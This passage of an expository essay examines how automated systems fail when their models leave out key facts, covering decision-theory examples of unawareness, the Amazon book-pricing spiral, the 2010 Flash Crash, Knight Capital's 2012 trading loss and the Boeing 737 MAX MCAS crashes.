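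| | Loss of 200, per case | Loss of 200, million cases | Loss of 50, per case | Loss of 50, million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | −1.01 | −1,010,000 | 0.49 | 490,000 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act only in harmless cases | 0.99 | 990,000 | 0.99 | 990,000 |

With a loss of 200, a system that cannot distinguish the cases does best by never acting, and being able to distinguish them would be worth 0.99 per case. With a loss of 50, it does best by always acting, which yields 0.49 per case, so being able to distinguish them would be worth 0.99 − 0.49 = 0.50. The two policies are equally good at a loss of 99. In both examples, the code may have no bugs and the payoffs may be exactly what the owner wants.

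Accuracy is a poor guide here. A developer who tuned the system to be right as often as possible would make it always act, because acting is the right choice in 99% of cases. With a loss of 200, that policy would lose about a million, while never acting would lose nothing despite being wrong in 99% of cases.

Imperfect knowledge can still be valuable. Suppose a new sensor detects nine in ten of the harmful cases and raises a false alarm in one in twenty of the harmless ones. With a loss of 200 for each harmful action, a system that acts only when there is no alarm gains an average of 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.001 × 200, or about 0.74 per case, which is three quarters of the value of perfect knowledge.

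### Uncertainty and unawareness

A system can adopt the policy of never acting only if it represents the possible loss. A system that represents the loss but cannot tell which cases are harmful is *uncertain*. It can still calculate that acting loses money on average, and abstain. *Unawareness* means having no representation of a possibility at all. An unaware system has only the gain of 1 in its world model, so it expects to earn a million from a million cases, acts every time and loses 1,010,000.

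With a loss of 200, making the system aware of the risk adds 1.01 in value per case, and enabling it to recognize the harmful cases adds another 0.99. If the loss is only 50, awareness alone adds nothing, because a system that knows about the risk should still act every time. Unawareness does the most damage when the overlooked harm is large enough to change the decision.

A common safeguard is to make a system stop or ask a person when its confidence is low. This works if the system's estimates are reasonable, but it fails when the system's model leaves out a relevant factor, because the omission does not lower its confidence. Testing may not reveal the omission. If 1% of cases are harmful, a trial of 100 cases has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of including none of them.

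Economists have found unawareness hard to describe mathematically. Their standard models list all possible states of the world, and a person knows something if it is true in every state he considers possible. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of somebody who is having a house built and has never considered that city regulations might forbid his planned driveway. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, whereas an uncertain person would realize that he needed to check.

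Dekel and colleagues proposed three conditions for unawareness:

- A person who is unaware of something neither knows it nor knows that he doesn't know it.
- Nobody can know that he is unaware of a particular thing.
- A person who is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Each condition is plausible, but together they rule out unawareness in a model where people know everything that is true in all states. Suppose the builder's client is unaware of the regulation. By the third condition, he is also unaware of his unawareness. By the first, he therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know of his unawareness. But by the second, nobody ever knows of his own unawareness, so it is true in every state that the client doesn't know of his. He must therefore know that he doesn't know of it, which is a contradiction. Dekel and colleagues also proved a version with a weaker assumption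 about knowledge. The underlying problem is that in the standard models, people understand the full list of states too well.

The 1998 theorem rules out unawareness in standard models only under its own assumptions, and other researchers have since found ways around it. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a more general model that allows unawareness. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, kept the standard model but revised the assumption about what people automatically know. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, objected that the proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to describe what somebody thinks. If the conditions need to hold only in states that represent real situations, a standard model with three states can contain unawareness.

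Fritz and Lederman also distinguish a person who is not attending to something from one who lacks the concepts to think of it. In machines, the two problems need different fixes. If a system has a variable for a danger but its decision rule ignores that variable, a programmer can connect the two. If it has no such variable, somebody must think of the danger and then find a way to detect it.

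## The 2010 Flash Crash and systems that do not model their own effects

The prices of two new copies of a book on Amazon show what happens when a system's world model leaves out the system's own effects. In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology, on the site. Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping.

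Each of the two shops with a new copy used a program that set its price from the other's. A shop called profnath charged slightly less than its competitor, bordeebook, which in turn charged about 27% more than profnath, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reported. Profnath's exact multiplier was 0.9983, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). Bordeebook's was 1.270589, a figure of Eisen's that appears in Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. When each shop had updated once, both prices had therefore grown by a factor of

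0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price doubles about every three rounds and rises from $1.73 million to $23,698,655.93 in eleven rounds. The listing peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed.

Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, but the only prices that satisfied both rules at once were zero. If bordeebook had charged only 0.1% more than profnath, the product of the two multipliers would have been just below one, and both prices would have fallen towards zero. Neither rule estimated the book's value, although used copies were on sale on the same site for the price of a textbook, or accounted for its own effect on the other shop's price. The mistake did little damage because nobody had to buy the book and the shops could change their prices back.

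### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

A year earlier, a rule almost as simple had controlled $4.1 billion. The main account of the Flash Crash comes from the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) printed an edited summary of their findings. According to the summary, worries about European government debt had unsettled trading all day, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones share index was already down about 2.5%.

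The crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was then worth roughly $55,000. Waiting buy orders for the E-Mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale was likely to push the price down more than usual.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Minis to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Only two single-day sales in the preceding year had been as large, and one of them was by the same company. For that earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000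 contracts. This time the algorithm sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. As volume rose, the selling algorithm sped up. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

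Then the high-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves, which the regulators' staff called a "hot-potato" effect. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting buy orders dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 index points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony for CME Group, the exchange's owner. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (CME Group, 2010), and buyers came back. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

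The fall had spread to ordinary shares because arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, were buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. At about 2:45 many firms' trading programs paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. With so many buyers gone, some sell orders met only "stub quotes", placeholder bids at absurd prices posted to satisfy a duty to quote. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) recounts that Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

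By about 3:00 most prices had recovered, although the market-wide circuit breakers never triggered. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but only those at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, so investors who had sold at half price got nothing back.

### What the algorithm represented

The algorithm's pace depended on its 9% target and the market's volume over the previous minute, and it stopped when it had sold all 75,000 contracts. Several facts that mattered on 6 May had no influence on that pace:

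- the price, and how fast it was falling
- how long the sale was taking
- the quantity of buy orders waiting in the market
- whether buyers meant to keep the contracts or resell them within seconds
- the share of the volume that its own sales had caused

Some of this information was easy to get, because the exchange published prices, and the quantities on offer at nearby prices, in real time (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017, *The Flash Crash*). It did not publish who was trading, so no seller could have directly observed that the same few firms were on both sides of so many trades. *The Flash Crash* also cites evidence that half of the sell orders were limit orders, which specify a lowest acceptable price. The software must therefore have used prices when it placed those orders, even though price did not affect how fast it sold.

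The algorithm used volume as a stand-in for liquidity, the ease of selling without moving the price. A busy market can usually absorb more selling, but a minute full of buyers who keep their contracts can produce the same volume as a minute full of buyers who resell them, and the rule treated both the same way. According to the regulators' figures, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts up to 2:45, or some 2,700 a minute, while the price collapsed. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at well over twice that pace, while the price rose. The rule did not account for a shortage of buyers in either period, but there was a shortage only in the first.

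### How selling could speed up selling

Donald Marron's *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) interprets the regulators' findings as positive feedback, in which selling raised the trading volume and the higher volume made the algorithm sell faster. A simple calculation illustrates how strong such a loop can become under the algorithm's rule, though it does not show what happened that day.

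Suppose that trading unrelated to the algorithm amounts to V contracts a minute, and that buyers resell each contract the algorithm sells m times within the minute. If the algorithm sells s contracts in one minute, total volume is V + (1 + m)s, so in the next minute it sells

0.09 × [V + (1 + m)s]

Sales stop changing when this equals s, which happens at

s = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09(1 + m))

With V = 10,000, the results are as follows.

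| Resales of each contract (m) | Sales per minute once settled | Time to sell 75,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | about 1,957 | 38 minutes |
| 9 | 9,000 | 8 minutes |

The algorithm's instructions and the amount of unrelated trading are the same in all three rows; only the number of resales differs. Once 1 + m exceeds about 11.1, each contract sold causes more than one further sale in the next minute, so sales have no stable level and grow until the order runs out or something stops them. The booksellers' prices also had no stable level, because each round multiplied them by more than one.

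Subtracting the algorithm's own sales from the volume before taking 9% would only partly fix the problem. With nine resales, the settled rate falls from 9,000 to about 4,737 contracts a minute, still more than five times the 900 justified by the unrelated trading alone. The resales remain in the count, and the seller cannot identify them because the exchange conceals who is trading. Watching the price or the waiting buy orders would be more practical, since both reveal that buyers are running out, even if the reason is unclear.

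The real market was busier and more complicated. CME Group's figures imply that it traded more than 40,000 contracts a minute while the algorithm was running. Resales take varying amounts of time, and frightened traders change the rest of the volume too. The calculation also leaves out prices, which depend on how many buyers are left. Bayraktar and Munk (2017), in *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution*, studied a fuller mathematical model of such episodes in which every trader's beliefs are incorrect, so a single badly informed seller is the simplest version of the problem.

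### The dispute over the cause

Waddell & Reed, the seller, rejected the blame before the regulators had finished their work. In a statement printed in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it argued that its trades made up about 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbs sales of that size easily. It also pointed out that the E-Mini had rallied while the firm was still selling. CME Group made a similar case after the regulators' report came out. It argued that the orders were small and legitimate and accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. More than half of the contracts were sold as the market rose.

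These figures show that the algorithm did not push the price down alone, since other traders were doing at least 95% of the selling at the worst moment. But the algorithm's share may have been low partly because of the delay in its rule. An algorithm that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell well under 9% of the current volume whenever trading surges.

Share of total volume is also a doubtful measure of the order's effect when so much of the volume consists of the same contracts being traded back and forth. It is better to compare the algorithm's sales with the trades of investors who meant to hold a position, whom the regulators called fundamental buyers and sellers. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The algorithm sold 35,000, more than the entire gap. Subtracting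 its sales does not show what would have happened without them, because some buyers came in only after prices had dropped. But the comparison suggests that the market would have had far less to absorb in those 13 minutes if the order had been spread over five hours, as the company's earlier one was.

In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, head of the data firm Nanex, instead blamed an unnamed trader who bought 3,000 of Waddell & Reed's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through ten levels of buy orders. He thought this forced so many related securities to reprice at once that the resulting data overwhelmed computer systems. The SEC's chairwoman, Mary Schapiro, defended the official findings. If Hunsader was right, the algorithm supplied the contracts, but its lack of information about the market was a minor cause of the crash, since a better-informed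 seller could also have sold to that trader.

Kirilenko and colleagues had much better data, covering every E-Mini transaction on 6 May and the three preceding days, with the accounts on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. The 16 most active intermediaries, which they classed as high-frequency traders, never together held more than about 4,000 contracts. A larger group of slower intermediaries never together held more than 1,500. The order for 75,000 contracts was therefore more than twelve times what the two groups had shown they were willing to hold.

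The fast traders did not change their habits significantly as prices fell. The researchers measured, second by second, how the firms' holdings moved with prices, and found nearly the same relationship during the fall as on earlier days. The slower intermediaries did change their behaviour. The fast traders' consistency makes it hard to blame the crash on high-frequency programs that suddenly malfunctioned or turned predatory, and points back to the size and speed of the selling. But their normal habits were still harmful to a seller in a hurry, because they tended to sell just before the price dropped, on ordinary days as well as on 6 May. The market the algorithm sold into behaved largely as usual, but that behaviour was unsuited to such large, rapid selling.

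The regulators based part of their official account on an early version of this study, so its support for that account is not fully independent. The study also covers only completed trades, leaving out orders that traders placed and then withdrew.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined the links between markets. An E-Mini seller normally benefits from buyers elsewhere, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the equivalent shares or funds. Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down. The seller then had to rely on the buyers in one market, at great cost. Prices had stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and the stocks in which this happened first were the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge's account of the research.

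On this explanation, the algorithm's ignorance mattered a good deal, but the crucial fact it lacked, that the usual route to other buyers had closed, was specific to that afternoon. Waddell & Reed's defence relied on a general rule that E-Minis are easy to sell, which was true on most days and gave no warning. The algorithm could have reacted to the falling price without diagnosing the broken links, so a crude price limit might have worked nearly as well as a detailed model.

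Bad information may have affected other traders too. Aldrich and colleagues found that reported prices for SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, became increasingly out of date as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data system began to label the late trades as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, or the rush of trading may have slowed the reporting. Aldrich and colleagues called their observations preliminary, and the regulators' staff did not consider data delays the primary cause. If the delays did drive buyers away, out-of-date values in many firms' models contributed to the crash, along with the variables missing from one seller's model.

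Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have measured the danger in advance. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed an indicator, VPIN, in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2011). It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and averages the imbalance between buying and selling across them. A large imbalance suggests "toxic" trading, in which intermediaries keep losing to better-informed traders and may therefore leave the market. VPIN's inventors found that it was abnormally high in the hours before the crash.

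Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) disagreed in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, finding that VPIN predicted short-term volatility poorly and reached its record after the crash, not before. Easley and colleagues (2014) replied that Andersen and Bondarenko had tested a method that Easley's group did not advocate. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), Andersen and Bondarenko answered that VPIN moves with volume and volatility because of how it is built, and adds no predictive power when researchers control for both.

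If VPIN works, the seller could have consulted a warning that had been building for hours, which strengthens the case that more knowledge would have helped. If its critics are right, there was no such warning, but the seller still had ordinary signs of trouble. Volatility was unusually high, and waiting buy orders had more than halved before the sale began. The dispute therefore bears more on whether a crash was predictable than on whether it was prudent to sell $4.1 billion of futures with no regard to price.

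In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice alleged that Navinder Sarao, a futures trader working from London, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing". Spoofing means placing orders without intending to fill them, to mislead other traders. Sarao allegedly kept large sell orders slightly too far from the current price to execute, so that the market appeared to face heavy selling. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not settle whether his orders caused the crash.

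Aldrich and colleagues tested that claim against the complete record of E-Mini orders, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders far from the current price had piled up in the hour before the crash, consistent with the allegation. But on the sample days they examined, such imbalances had little or no relationship with later prices. They concluded that Sarao was probably not a necessary cause and could not have foreseen the result. A large sale carried out disruptively in an unsettled market was enough to explain the crash, and their simulation reproduced one under those conditions. They could not rule out that some programs were reacting to the distant orders.

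Their result supports the view that the selling algorithm mattered, but the Sarao case complicates the remedy. An algorithm that adjusted its selling speed to the orders waiting in the market would have had the information that the Waddell & Reed program lacked, but anyone willing to post and cancel orders could have manipulated it.

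## Knight Capital in 2012 and a system that did not know its own position

On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital kept trading after its orders were complete, because it had no working count of the shares it had already traded. The mistake lasted about 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash two years earlier, by contrast, had stopped once it sold the 75,000 contracts in its order. The main account of the Knight case is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

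Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The program at fault, a router called SMARS, accounted for roughly 1% or more of the national total.

### How the router lost count

A router takes orders from other parts of a broker's system and sends them to exchanges and other trading venues. It often has to split an order, called the *parent order*, into smaller *child orders* because no single venue has enough shares on offer. To buy 1,000 shares for a customer, a router might send out ten child orders for 100 shares each. It has to count the shares it has bought so that it stops sending child orders once the parent order is filled.

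SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which used a counter to add up the shares as venues executed the child orders and stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps to use it for another application, and Power Peg could no longer detect that a parent order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move, and the defect did no harm for seven years because Knight wasn't using the function.

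In summer 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg in the router. They also reused Power Peg's *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on each order that determined which function the router ran. A "yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code. Reusing the flag was safe only if Power Peg had been removed from every server.

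Staff installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The same flag now had two meanings, depending on which server received the order.

### The morning of 1 August

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent out child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Power Peg turned 212 small parent orders from retail customers into more than 4 million executions and 397 million traded shares, or about 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares for each customer order.

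Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 other companies, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later.

Knight's own trading also moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that stocks rose by about 4% where Knight built up large long positions and fell by about 4% where it built up large short ones, and that prices took a day to revert. Knight had therefore bought at inflated prices and sold at depressed ones. The router did not model this effect, but it would not have needed to if its counter had worked, because 212 small orders would hardly have moved prices.

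At the end of June, Knight's parent company had $365 million in cash and $1.5 billion in equity, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012). The company first put the loss at about $440 million (Mondo Visione, *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems*, 2012) and later at $461.1 million, including related costs (Knight Capital Group, 2012). It raised $400 million on 6 August by issuing new preferred shares, and the next year it combined with another firm, GETCO.

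According to WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, Knight's chief executive called the cause "a big bug". That description leaves open whether missing knowledge was itself a cause.

### Where the missing facts were

Almost all the information that could have stopped the trading was available somewhere at Knight. Another part of the order-handling system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS.

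The unwanted shares collected in what Knight called the 33 Account, which temporarily held, among other things, the results of trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. A large balance there could therefore mean that the firm was trading more than its customers had asked for. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. The unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that limit.

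When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions building up on PMON, a risk monitor that displayed positions after trades were made. PMON did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also raised no alerts and could not block orders, and its reports became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out which system was causing the buildup.

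The best chance to prevent the loss altogether came before the market opened. From 8:01, other orders, meant for early trading, caused an internal system to send a group of employees 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on these. The wording may also have been misleading, since "disabled" could suggest that an obsolete function was safely switched off.

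The New York Stock Exchange also noticed the problem and contacted Knight within minutes of the opening, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. Traders elsewhere were baffled that Knight kept trading, because firms like it usually have a switch that stops all trading at once. Wiener had worried about an operator who doesn't know when to press the off switch. Knight's staff could see that something was badly wrong, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they tried to repair it while it was still trading.

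### A repair that spread the fault

In one attempt, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This was a natural step, since the trouble had started the day the new software went into use. But the new code was working correctly and was the only thing keeping Power Peg from running on those servers. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on all eight servers.

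The trouble came from one server that lacked the new code, but the staff blamed the new code on the other servers. A flaw in that code could have produced much the same flood of orders, and removing it would then have been the right repair. The staff could have told the two explanations apart by comparing the software on the eight servers. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders in either case.

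The SEC's order gives no time for this attempt, so it is unclear how much of the loss the repair caused.

### The duties Knight broke

Since July 2011, the market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), had applied to US brokers with direct access to exchanges. It requires them to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also block erroneous orders, including those with an unreasonable price or size and those that look like duplicates.

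Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block an order. Some of its trading groups had position limits, but these did not include orders still waiting to be executed.

Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders came before SMARS, so they could not catch errors that SMARS introduced. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A router may have good reason to send extra child orders, since venues do not fill every one, but no sensible allowance would have covered thousands of trades for one small customer order. Knight capped the prices of SMARS's orders at 9.5% above or below the best price in the market, but the cap did not cover orders received before the opening and meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. It also did not limit how many orders the router could send at ordinary prices.

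The other breaches concerned how Knight managed its systems. It lacked adequate procedures for installing code and responding to incidents, and its written description of its controls was incomplete. The rule required Knight's chief executive to certify that the controls complied with it, but he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

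Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and that Monday its system generated price quotes from the data. The error cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The SEC (2013) announced the settlement as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost on the morning of the failure.

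### How early a threshold would have stopped trading

The market access rule doesn't specify a dollar amount for the capital threshold. Under the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers set the amount using their business judgment, but they are expected to show how it meaningfully limits exposure.

Suppose that Knight's unwanted positions, long and short combined, grew at a steady pace from zero to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. Suppose also that an automatic control checked every order without delay, and that the loss was always about 7% of the position. The positions would have grown by about $148 million a minute.

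The actual pace was not steady. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that trading on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at about six times the average at 9:58 and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. A more realistic version therefore assumes that the pace rose evenly from zero for 28 minutes, then fell evenly to zero over the next 17. Up to the peak, the position after t minutes, in millions of dollars, is then

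6,650 × t² / (28 × 45)

The table gives results for three thresholds on new positions. The middle threshold equals the broker's net capital at the end of 2011, as given in Knight Capital Americas' *Statement of Financial Condition*. Net capital is a regulatory measure of a broker's financial cushion.

| Threshold | Time to reach it, steady pace | Time to reach it, rising pace | Approximate loss |
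|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (limit of the 33 Account) | 0.8 seconds | 37 seconds | $140,000 |
| $278 million (net capital) | 1.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes | $19 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | 13.8 minutes | $69 million |

The real times were probably between the two estimates. Trading is usually heaviest just after the opening, so an extra 12% in the first minute could have been a lot of shares. The estimated losses are probably too high for the smaller thresholds, because Knight would have moved prices less and had less to sell afterwards. Goldman Sachs bought Knight's actual portfolio at a discount.

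A firm-wide threshold could not have been very tight. At the end of 2011 the broker owned $1.39 billion of shares and had sold short another $1.34 billion in its normal business, so a cap on its total positions below about $2.7 billion would have stopped that business. A cap $1 billion above that level would still have prevented about 85% of the loss. Enforcing the 33 Account's limit would have prevented nearly all of it, but might also have halted trading on another day over a harmless $2 million mismatch. Neither control would have needed information about flags, servers or parent orders.

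### Held and available knowledge

Knight held most of the facts it needed, but they were not available to the router. An organization *holds* a fact if any part of it has the fact, whether in a database, an e-mail or somebody's memory. The fact is *available* to the part that acts only if it reaches that part in time and in a form that can change the action.

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives a formal reason why it is not enough for a system to hold a fact somewhere. If a condition must be true whenever an agent takes a certain action, the agent must know that it is true when it acts. Otherwise it could take the action in a case that looks the same to it but in which the condition is false. One of Moses's examples is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. If the machine loses contact with the bank, it must turn away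 even a rich customer, because it cannot check the balance the bank holds.

SMARS could safely send a child order only if the parent order still had shares left to fill. Power Peg could not distinguish complete orders from incomplete ones, so after sending some child orders, it could not safely send more. It kept sending them anyway, unlike a cash machine, which refuses to pay when it lacks the information it needs.

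A fact is useful only if the recipient can recognize what it means. Moses describes an agent that must print the largest number in a network. Receiving the number 100 from a neighbour is enough if the agent knows that each neighbour passes on the largest number found so far, but not if the neighbour may be reporting only its own. Similarly, "Power Peg disabled" was useful only to a reader who knew that Power Peg should no longer have been on any server.

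A fact that nobody has is usually harder to supply than one that someone in the firm already knows. Before the Moerdijk explosion, Shell would have had to run a new laboratory test to learn that ethylbenzene reacted with its catalyst. Knight needed only a connection between two of its own systems, or a second technician to check eight servers. But someone has to foresee which part of the firm will need which fact, and that is difficult when the firm has many separate systems. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* still lists among its findings that brokers rely too much on stand-alone risk controls and fail to consider them together.

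## Aircraft and power-grid controllers that act on a few sensor readings

Every Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the same angle, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the program that moved the plane's tail, used only one of them at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS pushed two airliners into dives because of false readings, and 346 people died. As at Knight Capital, the system contained information that could have prevented the disaster, but that information did not reach the part that acted.

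### What MCAS was for and how it grew

Boeing developed the MAX from a 1967 design that sits low to the ground, so it mounted the new model's larger, more efficient engines higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. In a demanding test turn, pilots who pulled back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but US rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried small vanes on the wings, found them inadequate and added MCAS. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

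The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, describes how the design of MCAS changed. At first MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the first crash, does not include G-force among the final version's inputs. MCAS could therefore move the stabilizer about four times as far as before, but it had apparently lost a measurement that could have shown the aircraft was not in a hard manoeuvre.

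In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting that month decided against a redesign because they expected other systems to react to such a fault too, and the effect of MCAS to be small in comparison.

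Boeing relied on the crew as the safeguard, assuming that pilots would recognize an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited that test in six internal documents but apparently never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about it.

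### Why repeated activation mattered

Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with switches on the control column, but five seconds after they released the switches, it would push the nose down again if the angle reading was still high. The design assumed that pilots would always return the stabilizer fully to neutral between activations. If they corrected only part of each movement, the rest added up, because the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation and nothing capped the total.

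If the stabilizer starts 5 degrees from its nose-down stop and nobody corrects it, MCAS would need nine activations to reach the stop with the original limit of 0.6 degrees, but two with the later limit. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations, the column became too heavy to move.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabilizer from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

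### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The engineer reported a satisfactory installation test, but some photographs offered as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft. In a later trial, the same test detected a misaligned sensor.

On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the control column started shaking just after takeoff to warn of a stall, and it shook for about 96 minutes. The nose kept dropping. After the stabilizer had moved automatically three times, the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor and adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. He reported mismatched airspeed and altitude readings, but not the shaking column or his use of the cutout switches.

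The crew of flight 610 took over the aircraft the next morning without that information. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer corrected too little, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

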